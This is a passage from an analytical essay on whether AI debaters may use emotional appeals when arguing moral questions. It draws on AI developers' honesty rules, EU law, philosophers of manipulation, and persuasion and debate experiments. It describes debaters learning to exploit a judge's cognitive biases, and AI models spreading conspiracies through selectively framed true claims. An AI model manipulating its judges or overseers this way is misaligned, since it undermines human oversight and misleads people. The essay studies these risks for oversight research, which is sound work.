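If the debater adds that the man died of the infection when he is alive, the appeal is inaccurate but still relevant, because a death from the operation would count against kidney sales. If the debater truthfully adds that the man's son drowned the same year, the appeal is accurate but irrelevant. The judge may rightly pity the father, but the drowning had nothing to do with the operation.

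A story can also mislead without containing a false sentence. The debater might describe the man's worst week and leave out that he was back at work within two months. Askell and Carlsmith address this with a separate rule against creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar methods. It would also cover a debater who lets the judge assume most sellers get infections when few do.

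Relevance is harder to judge. The other debater may reply that an illegal clinic removed the kidney and a licensed hospital would have treated the infection, so the infection is weak evidence against a legal market. The first debater may answer that the real wrong was using a poor man's debt to get part of his body, which a licensed hospital would do too. The story's relevance then depends on what would make kidney sales wrong, which is what the two sides are debating. The justices in *Payne* had the same problem with the grandmother's testimony. A rule requiring relevance can exclude mention of the drowned son, but it can't settle the argument about the clinic.

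The two halves of Anthropic's rule can also conflict. A debater might choose the labourer's story because one man's story moves people more than a complication rate does. The appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may also exploit a bias. The debater is responsible for that choice, even though every description has to begin somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the excuse to one a job applicant might make after shoving a rival off a crowded train. Some bumping was inevitable, but he chose to shove his rival. One way to reconcile the two halves is to ask whether the judge would give the story the same weight after seeing the complication rate. If so, the debater hasn't gained anything from the bias.

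Askell and Carlsmith treat self-interest more strictly than emotion. Claude may point out that a choice would benefit someone, but may not use an appeal to self-interest, such as a bribe, to convince them that something is true. The same line between choices and beliefs would be difficult to draw for emotion in a moral debate, because the judge has to form a belief about how people ought to act.

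### Arguing for an assigned side

The constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true. A persuasive essay that a user asks for is performative, meaning both sides know it is not a direct expression of Claude's own views. Claude can therefore write one without lying, even if it disagrees with the conclusion.

In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, each debater chooses its own answer, so the debater could be sincere. But if the organisers assign the sides, a judge who knows this also knows that either debater may be arguing for a view it doesn't hold. The statement "selling a kidney is degrading" is then performative. The rule against manipulation is one of the honesty rules, so it is doubtful that this rule binds the debater.

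On a narrower reading, the exception applies only when both sides know that a statement isn't sincere. It would then cover the debater's conclusion, because the judge knows that the organisers chose it, but not the infected wound, which the judge will probably take as a fact. This reading seems more sensible, and it would still require the debater to get the facts right. It would do less to prevent the exploitation of biases, because a debater who spends a whole turn on the smell of the wound may not be asserting anything false.

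A judge can also know that a speech is a performance and still be moved by it, as people are at the theatre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama and using misdirection in games may not be wrong at all. But theatre audiences come to be moved, and poker players try to bluff each other. A debate judge agrees to hear one-sided arguments in order to find the better answer, which doesn't mean agreeing to be misled.

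The constitution's rules on avoiding harm still apply to performative speech. Claude has to consider how likely, severe and widespread any harm would be, whether the people affected have consented, and how vulnerable they are. The constitution lets businesses that build on Claude turn off its habit of giving balanced perspectives, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. A student practising against a one-sided opponent has chosen to do so and risks little. But if developers use a debate's verdict to train a model that millions of people will consult, a misleading story in that debate could do much more damage, though the damage would be hard to trace back to it.

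Under the constitution, Claude's highest priority is to avoid undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. When people use a debate to check an AI system, a debater that deliberately misleads the judge arguably undermines that oversight, whether or not its assertions are sincere. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a model trained only to debate might fall outside it.

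### OpenAI's rules and European law

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values behind the Spec, and honesty and human agency are the most relevant to emotional appeals. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and support for human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

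The labourer's story passes the first standard if it is true. Whether it passes the second depends on how it affects the judge. It may help the judge understand what a bad recovery is like, or it may leave the judge too upset to follow the reply. The same true story could therefore be acceptable with one judge but not another, and the debater would have to predict how a particular judge will react.

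*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email they might later regret. The model may help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. A debater who makes a judge angry and hopes for a verdict before the anger fades is doing the opposite of helping someone reflect.

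As with Claude, instructions can change what the model does. Mowshowitz notes that a user can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, and that OpenAI's "red lines" haven't changed. OpenAI's 2025 wording of them includes a commitment not to allow targeted or large-scale manipulation with its models, which seems aimed more at propaganda campaigns than at a single debate.

Both companies' documents describe how models should behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of older models, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation.

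The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system there. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that significant harm must be reasonably likely. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban applies only if a system meets every condition, which Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* sets out in tables.

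The labourer's story would almost certainly be legal. The judge knows that the debater is telling it to persuade, and under the Commission's guidelines, lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Even a debater who lied about the man's death would probably fall outside the ban, because one wrong verdict in an experiment is unlikely to cause significant harm. The law sets a minimum standard for products, so a debate could be legal and still be a poor way to find the truth.

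According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This is the feature of the ban most relevant to AI debate, because a debater rewarded for winning could learn manipulative techniques that its developers never planned or noticed.

### Aristotle's bent ruler

The demand for relevance is much older than AI. In ancient Athens, hundreds of jurors heard a case with no professional judge to exclude anything, and defendants sometimes brought their weeping children to court. Aristotle begins his *Rhetoric* by criticising speakers who move jurors to anger, envy or pity. He compares this to bending a ruler before measuring with it, and he approves of courts that kept speakers to the subject. But in the second book he explains in detail how to arouse the same emotions.

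Scholars disagree about how to reconcile the two passages. One common answer is that Aristotle objected to feelings that come from outside the case, not to those the case itself justifies. This reading fits his definition of pity as pain at a serious harm to someone who doesn't deserve it, of a kind we might expect to happen to us or someone close to us. A speaker who wants the jurors' pity therefore has to show that the harm was serious and undeserved, and the opponent can dispute both.

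The comparison with a ruler suits a dispute about what happened. In a debate about kidney sales, as in the one about torture, feeling may be part of how the judge evaluates the question, so removing all of it might also distort the judgment.

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed the appeal to pity as a fallacy. In *Appeal to Pity* (1997), the philosopher Douglas Walton argued that whether it is one depends on the kind of dialogue, because an appeal is relevant if it contributes to the dialogue's goal. Pity can belong in a charity's request for money, because the reader is deciding whether to help, but it usually doesn't belong in an inquiry into what happened. A student's illness may be a good reason for a teacher to extend a deadline, but it doesn't make the essay any better.

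Walton also studied a case in which pity was relevant but the story behind it was apparently false. In October 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl tearfully told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, and later investigations didn't support her account. Such an atrocity would have been relevant to whether the United States should go to war, so a test of relevance alone would not have excluded the story.

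In an AI debate, the debaters are trying to win and the judge is trying to find the better answer. Walton's test is useful only if relevance is measured against the judge's goal, since otherwise anything that helped a debater win would be relevant.

### What the speaker thinks is fitting

Aristotle and Walton assess the appeal itself, but someone can make an apt appeal in bad faith. In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and draw attention to what matters most. In his account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

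In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack brings this up because he hopes her anxiety will make her give in. The threat is real and her fear may be a fitting response to it, but Jack is drawing her attention to her job when it has nothing to do with the decision. Anthropic's requirement that emotional appeals be relevant would rule this out too.

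People often disagree about which emotion is appropriate, so Noggle uses the influencer's own standard. He compares manipulation to lying. A person who says something they believe is false is lying, even if it turns out to be true. Similarly, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to produce an emotion that the influencer thinks is inappropriate. Influencers can therefore tell when they are breaking the rule.

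Noggle's test allows vivid descriptions. He says you aren't manipulating a listener if you describe starving children in Rwanda in detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves. He rejects any list of inherently manipulative techniques, because the same technique can lead a person towards the ideal or away from it. By the same test, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating people, although Noggle thinks the racist may be doing something worse.

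Other philosophers put less weight on what the influencer believes. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that they fall short of these ideals, in a way that is typically or probably not in their self-interest. Michael Klenk thinks a manipulator is negligent, and uses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Applied to the labourer's story, and taking Barnhill's ideals to be objective, the three accounts would probably give these answers to the question of whether the debater manipulates the judge:

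| The debater's attitude to the judge's strong pity | Noggle | Barnhill | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it fits, but it doesn't | No | Yes, if it is also against the judge's interests | No, if the debater was trying to reveal reasons |
| Thinks it doesn't fit, but it does | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doesn't care whether it fits, and it does | Unclear | No | Yes |

Barnhill's condition about self-interest suits advertising better than debate, because a judge who votes the wrong way on kidney sales usually loses nothing, and the harm falls on patients or sellers. Klenk's account suits AI debate best, because a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to consider whether its story reveals anything. But under this account, a debater that tells an accurate and relevant story only to win is also manipulative, so the judge couldn't detect the manipulation by reading the transcript.

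### A debater without settled beliefs

To apply Noggle's test, we would need to know how much pity the debater thinks is fitting, how much it thinks the judge already feels, and how it expects the story to change that. Noggle admits that this is very hard to find out about a stranger, so he recommends teaching people to examine their own intentions instead of setting up a system of blame and punishment. Anthropic's approach is similar in that Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read.

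That recommendation assumes the speaker has a settled view to examine. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and the models Cheung and colleagues tested could give conflicting moral advice depending on how a question was worded. If a model calls pity for the labourer fitting under one wording and sentimental under another, it may have no view for the debater to depart from.

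A developer could get around this by treating a model's consistent answers as its beliefs. Before assigning sides, the developer would ask the model in many neutral ways how much weight the labourer's story deserves. Suppose the answers range from 3 to 5 out of 10. By the model's own standard, a debater would then mislead the judge by trying to get them to give the story a weight of 9, but not by aiming for 5, even though the model is uncertain. The developer would still have to work out what weight the debater was aiming for, and might not be able to tell from its words alone.

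The test would also interfere with the purpose of the debate, which is to let the judge check the model's opinions. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they share the same range, so neither is allowed to push the judge's pity outside it. The judge would then tend to end up near the model's own opinion of the story.

A stricter rule from the political theorist Keith Dowding would make the problem worse. His ideal conditions for democratic persuasion forbid speakers to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A debater assigned a side it disagrees with could make few arguments. If AI systems feel nothing, the rule would bar them from all appeals to emotion, even accurate and relevant ones.

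Klenk's account may be easier to test because a developer can look at how the debater chooses its appeals. The developer could give the debater two versions of the labourer's file, one in which the operation caused the infection and another in which he caught it a year later from an unrelated injury. A debater that tells the story the same way in both cases is disregarding whether the story reveals a reason. This test wouldn't require the model to have a settled view about how much pity is fitting, though a debater might behave better if it recognised the test.

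Like Noggle's sincere racist, a model with bad values might sincerely regard the labourer's pain as trivial and persuade the judge to agree. By Noggle's test, the model wouldn't be manipulating anyone, even though people hope debate will expose models like it.

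## Experiments on AI debate and AI persuasion

Written rules against manipulation matter only if the way a debater argues can change the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each made three speeches and could interpret the evidence but not invent any. The researchers then rewrote only one side's arguments to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment, changing their order, length, vocabulary and logic. None of the changes was an emotional appeal, and the researchers avoided stories about serious crimes so that the task wouldn't distress anyone.

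Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues altered the truthful side as often as the untruthful one, so this was not a shift towards the truth. The estimated effects of the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

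These figures probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary change of style, because the researchers first showed each altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away. But training a debater to win involves a similar selection, since it strengthens whatever has worked on the judge.

The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect a judge from it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have just voted against.

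Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the altered speeches, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. A judge in a debate about whether torture is ever permissible has no such evidence to check.

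### Debates about facts

People can still learn from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the improvement in the debate group seems to have come from having an opponent.

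The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it. The judges began below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the general topic. Guessing at random after the debate would also have raised their score to about 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than that. The improvement was larger when judges voted in small groups, whose share of correct decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

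Confident judges were also right more often. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The experiment didn't test emotional appeals, which might weaken that link by making judges more confident without making them better informed.

Most AI judges gained little. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told models beforehand to hold a true or false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by seven and ten points, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. Some of these models had less room to improve than the human judges, but that can't explain why others got worse. These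 results fit Irving and Askell's guess that debate would help some judges and harm others.

None of these debaters had been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that did train debaters to win, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Winning when there is no right answer

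The same group had already tried debate on questions with no agreed answer, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They started with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral or causal scenarios and the rest were contentious matters of opinion. To find out what four AI models believed, they asked each model every question five times and then again in different words. They dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer. That left 145 questions, so the debates excluded many of the cases in which wording most affected the models' answers.

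Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, judged the debates. Since nobody could say which verdicts were correct, Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often the judge picked a debater's side. They also calculated Elo ratings, where, as in chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. OpenAI's o3 ranked first, winning more than 70% of its debates.

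A debater's win rate rises by the same amount whether it wins by pointing out a duty that the judge had overlooked or by flattering the judge. Win rates also depend on what the judge already thinks. In one format, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing each side. On average, about 85% of those verdicts favoured the same answer. The debaters may therefore have had little influence on many of the verdicts, and their win rates partly reflect which side they happened to defend.

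In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that such a judge would like, but rarely switched without a description. A model that changes its conclusion to suit the judge may well change its tone too.

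Models also won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' opinions, so a model defending its own belief was often defending the judge's as well. The models' arguments for what they believed don't seem to have been better. When a version of GPT-5 compared a model's arguments on both sides of a question, it tended to rate those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

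### Facts or feelings

Research on how a single AI system persuades people has come closer to testing emotion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight kinds of instruction to a model, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, and later researchers used that instruction when they wanted an AI system to be as persuasive as possible.

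In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts persuaded people in text conversations about British policy. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could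 hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

This evidence suggests that AI systems persuade more through information, or what looks like information, than through emotion. It isn't conclusive, because limiting an AI system to about 50 words leaves less room for a moving story as well as for facts. People who talked to the limited AI rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, but they also felt less understood.

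In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have turned to stories when the facts weren't working.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased them by 21.3 pence. But people also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion. The researchers warn that people who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything. Still, facts about what a pound can do for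 a child are emotional, and Lindauer and colleagues' "rational" appeal had also upset its readers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict while the effect is strongest.

Researchers have to vary emotional appeals deliberately to see what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using real petitions on causes such as child poverty, asylum seekers' right to work and the suffering of mother pigs. They gave AI models one of eight instructions, including one to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid imagery and talk of injustice, and another to supply facts about the issue.

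All eight instructions made people more likely to sign the petition, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue produced the smallest increase. The emotional instruction's increase was between that and the third-largest, 20.6 points, so it beat the facts by at most 4.4 points. But the facts were among the most effective at changing people's opinion of the petition. Across the eight instructions, how much an instruction changed opinions had no clear relation to how much it increased signing.

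A judge who decides that a farming practice is wrong doesn't have to do anything about it, so a verdict is more like an opinion than a signature. Facts may therefore sway debate judges more than outrage does. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the conversations may have got them to act on that support. However, these people heard only one side. In a debate, an opponent can dispute a fact, but it is less clear how they would answer a judge's outrage.

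### Accurate claims and one-sided stories

If people can't tell which claims are true, one response is to require the AI to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. With permission to lie, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for it, and lowered belief by 12.9 when arguing against it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed about the same, at 11.0.

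The instruction reduced the share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. Costello and colleagues think it still persuaded people by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

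An accuracy rule would therefore do little about a true but one-sided story, such as that of the labourer who sold a kidney. It would probably also help less in a moral debate than it did with conspiracy theories. Fact-checking classified 91% of those theories as false, so a model that kept to the facts had trouble defending them. On kidney sales, each side can make many true points, so keeping to the facts would not necessarily push a debater towards the better answer.

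An opponent may be more useful than the rule. After the conversations promoting conspiracies, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation. But a one-sided story may contain no false claims, in which case the opponent has to supply what is missing and the judge has to give it enough weight.

### Deferring to AI on moral questions

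People might also accept an AI's recommendation without paying much attention to the case it makes. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online.

Advice influenced people's answers equally whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In a second experiment, the AI first gave some participants absurd advice, such as dealing with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. They rated the AI much worse than participants who had received only sensible advice did, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced both groups equally.

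The third experiment varied the reasons. All 663 participants read a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some also read sensible reasons, some a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some nonsense about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. The sensible reasons were no more persuasive than the summary. The nonsense moved people about seven points out of 100 away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They cite a similar finding by Krügel and colleagues (2026) that adding a justification to AI advice about sacrificing one person for others made no difference.

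The third experiment may underestimate how much people care about reasons. The neutral summary already included the main reason for breaking the promise, the $300 offer. And the sensible reasons, such as that the uncle would probably understand, were mostly ones a reader could have thought of.

A debate judge can't simply defer to the AI, because two AI systems recommend opposite answers. If both answers seem good enough, the quality of the reasons could settle the verdict, but so could the order of the speeches or the more moving story.

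### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested emotional appeals in AI debates on moral questions. The debate studies did not vary emotion, and the studies that came closest to doing so did not include an opposing debater.

| Study | Did two sides argue? | Were the questions moral? | Did researchers vary emotional appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | Yes | No | No |
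| Carro and colleagues, scientific developments | Yes | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, subjective questions | Yes | Many were | No |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | No | Political, some with a moral side | Indirectly, through stories and moral values |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts | No | Policy and charity | No, but they asked donors about emotion |
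| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | No | Political, some with a moral side | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | No | No | No |
| Landes and colleagues, everyday dilemmas | No | Yes | No |

An experiment to fill the gap would need to separate how moving a passage is from whether it is relevant to the question. For example, two AI systems could debate whether farmers may keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn round in. The debater opposing the crates would describe one sow. In some versions, it would report that the crate has given her sores. In others, it would report that she later died when a lorry taking her to another farm crashed, which is sad but has nothing to do with crates.

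The researchers would write each fact in a flat version and a vivid one, making four passages. The flat and vivid versions should contain the same information and be equally long, since an argument may win because it is longer. People on both sides of the question should agree beforehand that the crash is irrelevant. Each judge would then read one debate containing one of the four passages, with everything else, including the opponent's speeches, kept the same.

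The important result would be how much vivid language changes verdicts for each fact. If a vivid description of the crash wins as many extra votes as a vivid description of the sores, judges are responding to the feeling regardless of its subject, and a rule against vivid language would lose little. If only the vivid description of the sores wins extra votes, vividness may be helping judges take in a relevant fact, and the rule would remove evidence.

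Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose vividness moves verdicts by 8.6 points for the sores, as much as the altered speeches did in the detective debates, and not at all for the crash. If verdicts split roughly evenly, researchers would need about 1,060 judges for each passage, or 4,240 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than eleven times the number who judged the detective debates, but fewer than the 6,923 people whom the AI systems and human experts tried to persuade.

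Even a clear difference wouldn't show that judges who voted against crates after reading about the sores were right. The researchers could ask them again a week later, after they had read plain accounts of both sides, and count how many kept their verdicts. They could also run a parallel debate on a factual question with a known answer, such as whether a bridge will hold a train, to test whether vivid passages make judges less accurate. Another group could read a reply in which the opponent points out that a description of the crash is not evidence that the bridge will fail. If that reply removed the effect, debaters could counter vivid passages without a rule banning them.

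Researchers could also test the same passages on AI judges, which might react differently from people and from one another. In another experiment, they could train debaters to win on moral questions and count how often the debaters bring up emotionally moving but irrelevant facts. If the count rose during training, the debaters would be learning to make such appeals without being told to.

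## Four rules tried on one debate

Until someone runs such experiments, we can compare possible rules by trying four of them on the same debate. The debate and its figures are invented. A city is paying for a three-year course of treatment for Ines, a six-year-old with a muscle disease. The last year will cost $600,000. If she finishes the treatment, she will probably live to adulthood, and if she doesn't, she will probably die within a year. The same money would vaccinate 20,000 children against meningitis, at $30 each, and prevent about four deaths over ten years. Should the city stop paying for Ines and buy the vaccinations?

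The debater who says no describes Ines. Before the treatment she couldn't sleep without a ventilator, and last month she walked into school holding her brother's hand. A paper chain on her bedroom wall has a link for each week of treatment left, and she tears one off every Friday. The debater who says yes gives the cost, the number of vaccinations and the number of deaths, and adds that four deaths are worse than one. Everything both debaters say is true, and the judge sides with the one who described Ines.

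Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, put a similar choice to 651 American adults and 581 Swedish students. One child in Kenya would get a measles vaccine unless the participant chose to deny it to him and vaccinate five other children instead. The researchers paid for the vaccines participants chose. Some participants saw the name, age and photograph of the one child, some saw those of the five, some saw those of all six, and some saw none.

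| Children with a name and photograph | Americans who chose the one child | Swedes who chose the one child |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one | 48.8% | 27.0% |
| None | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| All six | 44.0% | 21.1% |
| Only the five | 26.4% | 26.8% |

Identifying the one child made Americans more likely to choose him. It seemed to make Swedes less likely to choose him, though that effect could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

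### Rewriting every speech in neutral language

The organisers could have a third AI system rewrite both speeches before the judge reads them. The system would refer to Ines as a six-year-old patient whose breathing and mobility have improved. It would leave out the paper chain, because that has no bearing on how much the treatment helps her. The speech for vaccination would hardly change.

This rule stops a debater from winning votes with touching, irrelevant details, but it also removes evidence. "Improved mobility" could mean that a patient can now lift one arm. A judge who has never seen a child on a ventilator may need the fuller description to understand what the city would be taking away.

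Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested this kind of rewriting on 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, most of them from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o toned down the more emotional argument, made the calmer one more emotional, or did both, and readers said which they found more convincing. Roughly 54% to 62% of their comparisons had the same result as before the rewriting.

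When the result changed, whether emotion helped or hurt depended on the subject. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. So neutral language might even help Ines, if her judges expect a question about health spending to depend on facts. Some of the changes are probably noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Also, no reader had to choose between opposing sides.

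People who checked a sample of the rewritten arguments gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the content, where 4 meant that only minor details differed. But in a debate about Ines, the two sides may disagree about those minor details. Chen and Eger also didn't separate justified emotions from unjustified ones, so their results can't show whether the rewriting removed a distraction or a reason.

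Which side gains from neutral rewriting may depend on who is judging. In the vaccine experiment, removing the one child's name and photograph lowered support for him by 13 points among Americans and seemed to raise it by seven among Swedes. The rule needs only one more AI system, but it gives that system a good deal of power, since even writing "patient" instead of "child" is a choice of frame.

### Telling the judge to disregard feeling

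Under this rule, the speeches stay as they are, and the organisers tell the judge to ignore any feelings about Ines. Jurors often fail to follow such instructions, and a judge who thinks pity for Ines is entirely appropriate has little reason to try. The instruction may stop only a judge who knows they are about to vote out of pity alone.

If the judge complies, the rule discards more evidence than rewriting does, because the judge has to set aside both the effect of the paper chain and any dread at the thought of a child who can't breathe. That favours vaccination, because a judge can compare four deaths with one without feeling anything. If the judge doesn't comply, Ines keeps her advantage and the organisers wrongly believe they have removed it.

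A judge may also overcorrect. In the second Swedish experiment, people who had seen the one child's name and photograph agreed more strongly that he should not get "special treatment" (4.15 on a six-point scale, against 3.10 among those who hadn't). Wiss and colleagues think this resistance helps explain why identifying him didn't win him support in Sweden. AI judges can do something similar. When Chen and Eger gave models a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 Turbo and one very small model began to count emotion against an argument more often than in its favour.

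The instruction is easy to write, but nobody can check whether the judge obeyed it. A narrower version would tell the judge to ignore the paper chain because it doesn't affect how much Ines would benefit. That would be easier to follow, but the organisers would have to decide which details are relevant themselves.

### Answering with a matched or altered case

The organisers could instead let the opponent answer a story with an equally vivid one, or with the same story changed in one respect. To match Ines, the debater for vaccination describes Daniel, a four-year-old in the city's last meningitis outbreak who had a headache at lunch and was dead by the next morning.

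This removes the advantage of having the only story without removing any evidence. But the judge now has a vivid story about one child on each side and may forget that the vaccinations would save four. The debater for vaccination has to repeat the number after telling the story.

In the American vaccine experiment, identifying all six children instead of only one reduced support for that one child by about five points. Among Swedes, the reduction was about six points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so a matched case may be a weaker remedy than it seems.

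Making people choose between the two options may do more. In Erlandsson's comparison of one identified patient with three unidentified ones, only 13% of those who had to choose picked the single patient. In an earlier paper using real donations, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov found that the preference for one identified victim over an identified group reversed when people had to choose between them.

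Direct comparison can also strengthen a preference for saving people sooner, which helps Ines because she is ill now and most of the meningitis deaths are years away. People who read about only one of Erlandsson's projects rated saving four patients now about as highly as saving six in a year. When people had to choose between the two projects, 80% chose to save the four.

The rule favours whichever side has better cases to draw on. Here that is probably still Ines's side, because the other side's victims are only predicted, as in Bloom's vaccine case. The rule also takes up space because each new case invites a reply. In a 3,000-word debate, two or three such exchanges would leave little room for anything else.

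If the opponent instead keeps Ines's story and changes one feature, the reply works like Dennett's variation test. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed a method of this kind for detecting status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers in which 60% of those with a reliable supply wanted to keep it and 6% preferred a cheaper, less reliable one. Of those who had the less reliable supply, 58% wanted to keep it and 6% preferred the reliable one.

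Their test has four steps:

1. Someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is better than either more or less.
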